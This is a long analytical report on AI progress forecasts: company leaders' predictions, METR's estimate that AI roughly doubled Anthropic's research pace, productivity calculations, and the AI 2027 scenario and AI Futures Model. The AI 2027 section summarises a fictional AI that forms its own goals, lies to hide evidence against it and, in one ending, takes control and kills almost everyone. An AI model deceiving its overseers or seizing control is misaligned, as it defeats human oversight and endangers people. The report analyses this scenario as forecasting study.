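OpenAI's goals are more specific about the work involved. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected the 2026 system to do AI research at the level of an intern.

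On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to step in at least once. The definition allows for such help, but the system could not yet be relied on to work alone for a day.

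METR's estimate that GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long software tasks about half the time makes the claim plausible. However, software tasks are only part of research. OpenAI also set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the result. The prediction arguably came true on time by a lenient standard, but outsiders can't fully check it.

OpenAI's 2028 goal, an automated researcher, is much harder than its intern goal. Fortune (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, but in OpenAI's data, high-level planning is still a minimal part of what its agents produce. Meeting the intern goal on time is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the researcher goal on time. OpenAI can also improve its chances of meeting both goals by moving people and computing power to them, whereas a forecaster who predicts FrontierMath scores has no such influence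 over the result.

### Google DeepMind and Elon Musk

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, or by October 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. To test a system's originality, he has proposed training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test has a clear answer, but a system could pass it and still lack other human abilities.

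Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can. Legg puts the chance of it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Because the standard is lower, Legg's earlier date is compatible with Hassabis's later one. The 65% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't, provided people can agree on whether it has.

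Musk, the founder of xAI, has given the boldest date. In September 2026 he wrote that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026). He was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had predicted in 2021 that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative. His own prediction has a clear deadline but an unclear target. Taken literally, it would be false if people still did better in even one field, such as plumbing. Musk also gave no probability or test.

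In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect, within about three years, AI systems that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had happened but felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of office work.

### How the leaders compare with other forecasters

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, AI experts underestimated 18 months of progress, but by less than superforecasters and the public did. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

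Besides the mathematics results, the comparison includes LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and two measures of how much people use AI:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
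| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their errors were mainly about what AI could do and how fast AI companies would grow.

Todd chose the questions and was also one of the forecasters. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and in the other two he predicted slower progress than occurred. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype. A finding that the companies were nearly right therefore also supports his earlier article. Still, readers can check the published forecasts and results, and Todd reports his worst miss, which was on famous mathematics problems.

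The finding about leaders is the least exact, because someone has to decide which public statements to include and when each came true. The code prediction, for example, was supposed to come true within six months, and it was late by anywhere from almost nothing to years, depending on when someone decides that it did.

If the rule also held for longer forecasts, the predicted dates would still fall well before 2050, the LEAP survey's median for AGI. Anthropic's "late 2026" was about 21 months away when the company wrote it, so if powerful AI took up to three times as long, it would arrive between late 2026 and mid-2030. Hassabis's two to three years would become October 2028 to October 2035. But Todd's results cover only 18 months, too short a period to show whether the delay stays proportional over a decade, and harder goals may face obstacles that don't affect a programming benchmark.

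People who habitually predict fast progress look accurate whenever progress is fast. Hinton made his 2016 forecast about radiologists with the same kind of confidence, and it failed. The leaders' optimism fit 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't show they can tell when progress will slow down.

### Inside knowledge and incentives

The best reason to listen to company leaders is that they know about unreleased models. An OpenAI executive who saw the Navier-Stokes proof before its release had better evidence about AI in mathematics than any superforecaster. Company leaders also know how much computing power their companies have ordered and which methods are working. This advantage is largest for forecasts of the next few months, since seeing a model six months early removes only a sixth of the uncertain period from a three-year forecast.

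Amodei also appears to have been wrong about Anthropic itself, despite his inside knowledge. In the autumn of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "many teams". Greenblatt thinks the claim was probably false by the usual measure, and points out that Amodei had an incentive to make his prediction look right and AI progress look fast. Greenblatt thinks precise written statements, such as those in the technical reports that accompany new models, deserve more trust than interviews.

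Early dates help a company raise money and recruit people who want to work on something historic, and they can also influence regulation. OpenAI announced its research goals alongside plans for $1.4 trillion of computing, and Anthropic's firmest date appeared in a summary of its advice to the government. These incentives don't make the forecasts false. Someone who sincerely expected powerful AI by 2027 would also raise money and lobby for new policies, so this behavior doesn't show whether the forecasts are sincere.

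Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if Amodei really expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei replied that the company has to order data centers a year or two ahead. If it bought $1 trillion of computing a year for the end of 2027 and its revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He was fairly sure about the technology but thought the large revenues could take another one or two years to follow, or even five. He also said that a company could be ruined if it bet on powerful AI arriving in mid-2027 and it arrived a year later. Amodei's spending plans therefore allow for a wider range of dates than Anthropic's website suggested.

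Some of Amodei's statements are also poor advertising. In September 2026 he called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Such a warning can still impress investors by implying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, but it also encourages rules that could cost Anthropic money.

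Greenblatt would like company leaders to make more predictions about the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria and more meaningful measures than lines of code. OpenAI could do the same for its 2028 goal by publishing the tests an automated researcher would have to pass and letting an outside evaluator run them.

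## AI research, and how far AI is already speeding it up

Most forecasts of broad expert-level AI before 2030 assume that AI will speed up AI research. In November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was causing most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on, but outsiders can roughly check the estimate against public benchmark scores, tests of AI's research skill, and trials with programmers.

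### Why this field affects the others

An AI that is good at AI research, unlike one that is only good at medical diagnosis, can help build better AI and so bring forward the date when AI beats experts at law, engineering or anything else. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict as much progress within months as would take many years at the current rate.

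Suppose AI needs six more years of progress at the old pace to exceed experts in some field. At 1.4 times that pace the wait is 4.3 years, and at twice the pace it is three. If the pace keeps rising, from twice the old pace in the first year to four times in the second, the wait is two years. Forecasters therefore need to know how large the speed-up is now and whether it will grow. This calculation covers only what AI can do, not how soon people use it.

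### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment and didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

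Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR's estimates of the change in pace were:

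| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% range understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. The result also depends on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects what the benchmarks alone can show, and its lower end would mean almost no speed-up.

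Including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by a return to the old pace. The newer models continued the faster trend, which makes that explanation less likely.

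### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps about 80%, which is a subjective judgment. Anthropic's researchers disagreed on how much to credit to AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

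For now, AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that their team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more of them. AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though some staff described early "signs of life".

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other companies speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

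The redactions matter more because an earlier public statement was less informative than the private version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

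METR also had reasons to be lenient with Anthropic. Criticizing the redactions could lose it future access to companies, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's record of criticizing Anthropic is somewhat reassuring, but anyone who quotes "twice as fast" is relying on METR's judgment as well as on the published scores.

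### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why with a three-step calculation. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She starts with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company's training computation and software efficiency each grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute grows 16-fold. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 16 × 16 = 256-fold. If training computation still grows only fourfold, software efficiency has to grow 64-fold, or 4 × 4 × 4, which is three years of progress at its old pace in one year.

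In general, if the overall pace rises to G times the old one, and software used to supply a share s of progress, software must progress k times as fast, where

k = 1 + (G − 1)/s

If G is 2, k is 3 when software supplied half of progress and 2.5 when it supplied two-thirds. Cotra also uses a range of 2.5 to 3.

The next step goes from software to the people who improve it. They need labor to think of ideas and program them, and computation to test them. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

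labor^a × experiment computation^(1−a)

where a is the weight given to labor. If the two inputs matter equally, a is one half, so making labor four times as productive only doubles the pace. To make software progress k times as fast with experiment computation on its old path, researchers have to work k² times as fast. That is 6.3 times for a k of 2.5 and 9 times for a k of 3. Cotra widens k to between 2 and 3, because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, and gets a range of 4 to 9.

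The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. The starting case in this table has an overall pace of 2, software supplying two-thirds of progress, and equal weights for labor and experiments. Each later row changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Software progress | Researchers' speed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Software supplied only half of progress | 3 times | 9 times |
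| Labor has 55% of the weight | 2.5 times | 5.3 times |
| Labor has a third of the weight | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| AI caused only 80% of the extra progress | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
| Overall pace is 1.4 times the old one | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Overall pace is 3 times the old one | 4 times | 16 times |

The overall pace matters most, but it is also what METR is least able to estimate precisely. Using the figure for all developers, 1.4, researchers would need to be only 2.6 times as fast. That would still be a large change in how they work, but much less startling.

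In her last step, Cotra accounts for research getting harder as people find the easier improvements. Before AI helped much, companies kept up by hiring and by buying more computation. Now they use up the easy ideas faster, while their staff grows at about the old rate. As an invented example, suppose the staff and the labor needed for the next improvement both used to grow by 20% a year. With software progressing 2.5 times as fast, the labor needed grows by 58% a year (1.2^2.5 = 1.58), and AI's contribution has to rise by about 31% a year (1.58/1.2) just to hold the new pace. For reasons like this, Cotra raises her estimate of today's labor speed-up to about 10 times, though she says much higher or lower values are plausible.

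Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one when they have to divide the job and explain it to one another.

### A check from the amount of code

The researchers' speed-up can also be estimated from code output instead of benchmarks. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a separate note, Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon study, calculated from this figure that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, they are √8, or about 2.8, times as productive overall.

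The 2.8 figure hardly changes with how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. It is more sensitive to how useful each line of code is. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, Kwa's more detailed version of the model gives 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a program to diagram a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

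If researchers work 2.5 times as fast, running Cotra's formulas in reverse gives software progress 1.6 times as fast and an overall pace 1.3 to 1.4 times the old one. That is close to METR's result for all developers and fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace. For the overall pace to reach twice the old one by October, researchers would have had to go from 2.5 to at least 6 times their old speed in about five months. That could have happened, since code output per person had more than tripled in the six months before. Kwa's estimate also leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and analysis. Still, the two methods agree better on an overall speed-up of about 1.4 than on one of 2.

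### Can AI choose good experiments?

Faster programming helps less if the experiments aren't worth running. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn of the company P-Zero Research tested AI's choice of experiments on eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

The AI under test acts as the researcher and can only describe experiments. A separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. This separates choosing experiments from programming them. The researcher keeps planning new experiments until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed. The 24 human experts worked through the same coding AI with the same limits.

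The main measure is how much computing the AI and the experts each need to get the same result. If the best expert attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the AI took 20, the AI is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

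This matters for Cotra's calculation because her formula treats computing for experiments as the scarce input. Needing less than half as much computing per result has the same effect as having more than twice as much computing. If AI chose all of a company's experiments and kept this advantage, software would progress about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3), even if people did everything else at the old speed.

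There are good reasons to expect less than that in practice. The tasks fit on one chip and have quick, reliable scoring, whereas a company's most important experiments can be huge and hard to interpret. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. The best of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

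The newest models reach a good result much sooner than older ones, but the quality of the AI's final results, relative to the experts', has improved at a steady pace, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout the period. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in any of the 540 AI submissions they classified. The human submissions contained none either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the tasks as to AI.

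*TasteVal* also gives the AI a problem to solve, while a research leader has to decide which problems are worth solving. Two other tests suggest that AI is weaker at choosing problems. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI chose the better of two proposals for safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree about 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AI read the literature up to 2025 and proposed new research, which the team compared with what people published in 2026. The AI's broad directions matched the field's, but its concrete methods were very different.

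These tests are scored on agreement with people, so a proposal better than anything researchers thought of would lose points. Even so, they fit the division of labor that METR described at Anthropic, where people still set the direction and AI does more and more of the work that follows.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate of 10. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its own trials with programmers support that caution.

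Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from their own software projects, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

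If they thought a task took 80% of the usual time when it took 119%, they overrated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce 12 to about 8, still within the range Cotra's argument requires. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same size as AI improves and people come to depend on it. The trial also used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it measured is out of date.

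METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated an overall time saving of 6%, and 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to help a lot.

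METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If developers withhold tasks like these, the trial will miss tenfold speed-ups even if they are common. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

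People asked how much AI helps them may also report how much faster they work rather than how much more value they produce. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Someone who makes three charts in the time one used to take is working three times as fast, but if only the first chart was needed, the other two add little to the research.

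The trials give good reason to distrust the polls but little idea of the true figure, because they covered outside programmers using tools from 2025, not Anthropic's researchers using unreleased models in October 2026. The figure of 12 is close to Cotra's 10, but this adds little support because both numbers could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

### Catching up

METR studied only Anthropic, whose progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the later gain came from catching up with competitors. Suppose the industry's best models gain 10 points a year on some index. One company gains only 5 points in the first year and falls behind, then gains 15 in the second and catches up. Its pace has tripled, although the industry has not sped up. A company that is behind can often gain quickly by adopting methods others have already shown to work.

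The figure of 1.4 for all developers still means a speed-up, but it is lower, as we would expect if this explanation were right. However, METR gives two other possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI progress and found that three had sped up, most likely with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older kinds of model. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, so some slow early months may lower the baseline and make the later rise look steeper.

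The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, which allows AI only five attempts at unusual machine learning problems and no outside tools, showed no change in pace, though it had little data from before 2024. AECI similarly provides evidence only about well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work. Many of its benchmarks are also close to saturated.

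### Waiting for computation

Cotra's formula assumes that faster researchers can always partly make up for scarce computation, which may be too generous. Suppose half the time on a typical project goes to waiting for training runs, and nothing can shorten the wait. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Cotra's formula would give √10, or 3.2. Even infinitely fast researchers could only make research go twice as fast, which is less than the 2.5 times needed to double the overall pace.

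If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, computation can't be that strict a limit. Researchers may have worked around it by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early, or choosing better ones, as the *TasteVal* results suggest they could. If the limit is that strict, AI has probably caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, and this is the most damaging of the redactions. Whether bottlenecks will limit the acceleration matters more for forecasts than the exact size of today's speed-up. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year, whereas a fixed limit on computation could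 hold the pace near its present level.

The assessment still surprised people who follow the subject. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts earlier. The next year of model releases should help distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should slow toward that of its competitors. If AI is doing more of the research, the faster pace should last and appear at other companies with models as capable as Anthropic's.

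## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier within a week of METR's report. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The group has since built a mathematical model of this process and moved its dates later once and earlier three times.

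### What happens in the scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a scenario that correctly predicted several developments, including sweeping limits on AI chip exports and models that write out their reasoning.

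Until the end of 2026, the AI in the story mostly gets better at programming. By early 2026 it makes software progress 1.5 times as fast as people would manage alone, co-author Eli Lifland told AXRP. In 2027 OpenBrain automates coding and then research. AI Futures Project gives a speed of research for each milestone:

| Milestone | Rough meaning | Pace of AI research, compared with people alone |
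|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | Does any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply | 4 times |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Does all AI research as well as the best people | 25 times |
| Superhuman Remote Worker | Exceeds people at remote work in general | 100 times |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Is far better than the best human researchers | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is far better than the best people at every intellectual task | 2,000 times |

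At 25 times the human pace, a year's progress takes about two weeks. At 2,000 times, it takes less than five hours.

The acceleration comes from a feedback loop. The supply of outstanding human researchers grows slowly because each takes many years to train. Once AI matches them, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow and use them to make AI better at research. If they succeed, the next improvement comes sooner. This is the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument fails if improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.

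In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated a median of about one year from the Superhuman Coder to superintelligence, with a wide range. They assumed no increase in training computation. In the AI 2027 story, the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027.

During that year China steals OpenBrain's best model, and the AI develops goals of its own. Researchers discover that it has lied about work that could expose it, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down with China only months behind. In one ending the company keeps racing, and by 2030 the AI controls nearly everything and kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, switches to AI that people can monitor more easily, and keeps control. Lifland told AXRP that the group had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on a few months' delay being enough, but couldn't make one seem realistic.

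### The authors' medians were later than 2027

When the group began writing, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median, according to Lifland. By publication that median had moved later, but 2027 was still about the most likely year. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, published these estimates for the Superhuman Coder alongside the scenario:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
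|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

To reach this milestone, the company would have to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power. Each agent would have to finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

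Because these were the authors' own medians, the lack of a Superhuman Coder at the end of 2027 would be only weak evidence against them. It would be stronger evidence against the November 2026 forecasts.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its calculations from earlier that year with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research judgment, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The main inputs are the computing power available for training and experiments, the number of human researchers, and estimates of how quickly AI gets better at coding and at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

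The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder, which could replace all of a company's programmers using 5% of the company's computing power. To estimate when that happens, the group extended METR's 80% time horizon to a level that it guessed would be enough. In December Kokotajlo set that level at three working years, or 6,000 hours, with a doubling time of 5.5 months. If AI starts with an 80% horizon of one hour, reaching that level takes 12.6 doublings, or 5 years 9 months. In April 2026 he chose a level of one working year and a doubling time of four months. From the same starting point, that takes 11 doublings, or 3 years 8 months, which brings the date forward by about two years.

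The full model converts the required horizon into effective compute and calculates when a company will have that much, rather than simply extending the line. The date moves later if companies can't keep expanding their computing power and staff at the present rate, and earlier if AI speeds up research or if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before.

In simplified form, the central equations are:

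effective compute = training computation × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

Experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work a company gets done, depends on both programming labor and computation. Better AI adds programming labor and improves research taste, so it increases research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become as software gets more efficient.

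Suppose software efficiency starts at 1, β is 0.5, and AI doubles research effort once. Software efficiency at first grows twice as fast. When it reaches 4, the divisor is 4^0.5, or 2, so growth is back at its original rate. The company has made some progress sooner, but it needs to increase effort again to keep up the faster pace.

An explosion happens only if effort keeps increasing faster than difficulty. If research taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and nothing else changes, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies its growth rate by 2^(m − β). With β at 0.5 and m at 0.7, the growth rate is multiplied by 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. With m at 0.3, the next doubling takes 15% longer and progress slows.

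At Lifland's median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. When they don't, growing computation can still produce superintelligence, but less suddenly. The model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

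The group acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses. The equations can show which guesses matter, but a precise date from the model is no more reliable than those guesses.

### Four revisions in eleven months

| Revision | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model with stronger diminishing returns | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
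| August 2026 | New methods using programmers' speed and company revenue | Slightly earlier than April |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 (all authors) |

The December revision mostly corrected the group's own reasoning. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model could put the Superhuman Coder in January 2027, while the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the modeled effect of AI's help before coding is fully automated. In the old model, doubling the speed of research in effect doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever, which the example above shows is wrong when returns diminish. Three other changes added about a year each: limits on computing for experiments, slower expected growth in computing and staff, and revisions to other settings.

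The group also found a programming mistake. To estimate the speed-up halfway between a present value of 1.1 and a future one of 8.5, the old code should have interpolated the part above 1:

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87

Instead it calculated 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic report that the mistake put the Superhuman Coder's arrival about nine months too early in one of their two models.

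By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had seen faster progress in programming than they expected, and they also moved their median forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier.

In August, Lifland and colleagues began to rely more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An Automated Coder's uplift is easier to guess than its time horizon. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

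They also fitted AI company revenue to capability and guessed what a company's revenue would be when it automated coding. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date, but he chose the settings for all three, which makes the agreement less impressive. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but accept that they may have been biased toward their existing views.

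### The November forecast

METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. The yearly gain on Anthropic's index rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so its contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use this figure in their November update.

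Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the authors' versions. At that time he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the authors think one will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

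In the December model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI had to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Like the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, this requirement excludes physical work. But the requirement depends only on what the AI could do, so the forecast doesn't have to include time for a panel to agree or for employers to adopt the AI.

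The group used several simple calculations, along with its full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps, as staff report it | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
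| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

The best argument for the forecast is that most of the simple methods give 2027 without assuming that AI will speed up research any further or that an intelligence explosion has begun. They do assume that recent trends will continue for about another year, and the group warns that staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

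The last row is less reliable because its February date comes from unusual runs. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would match the observed speed-up. A result this unlikely may instead mean that the model is wrong. If there was a 20% chance beforehand that it had a serious flaw, and a better model would have given the speed-up a 30% chance instead of 4%, the chance of a flaw is now 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04), or 65%. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's dates moved later.

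### How closely events have followed the scenario

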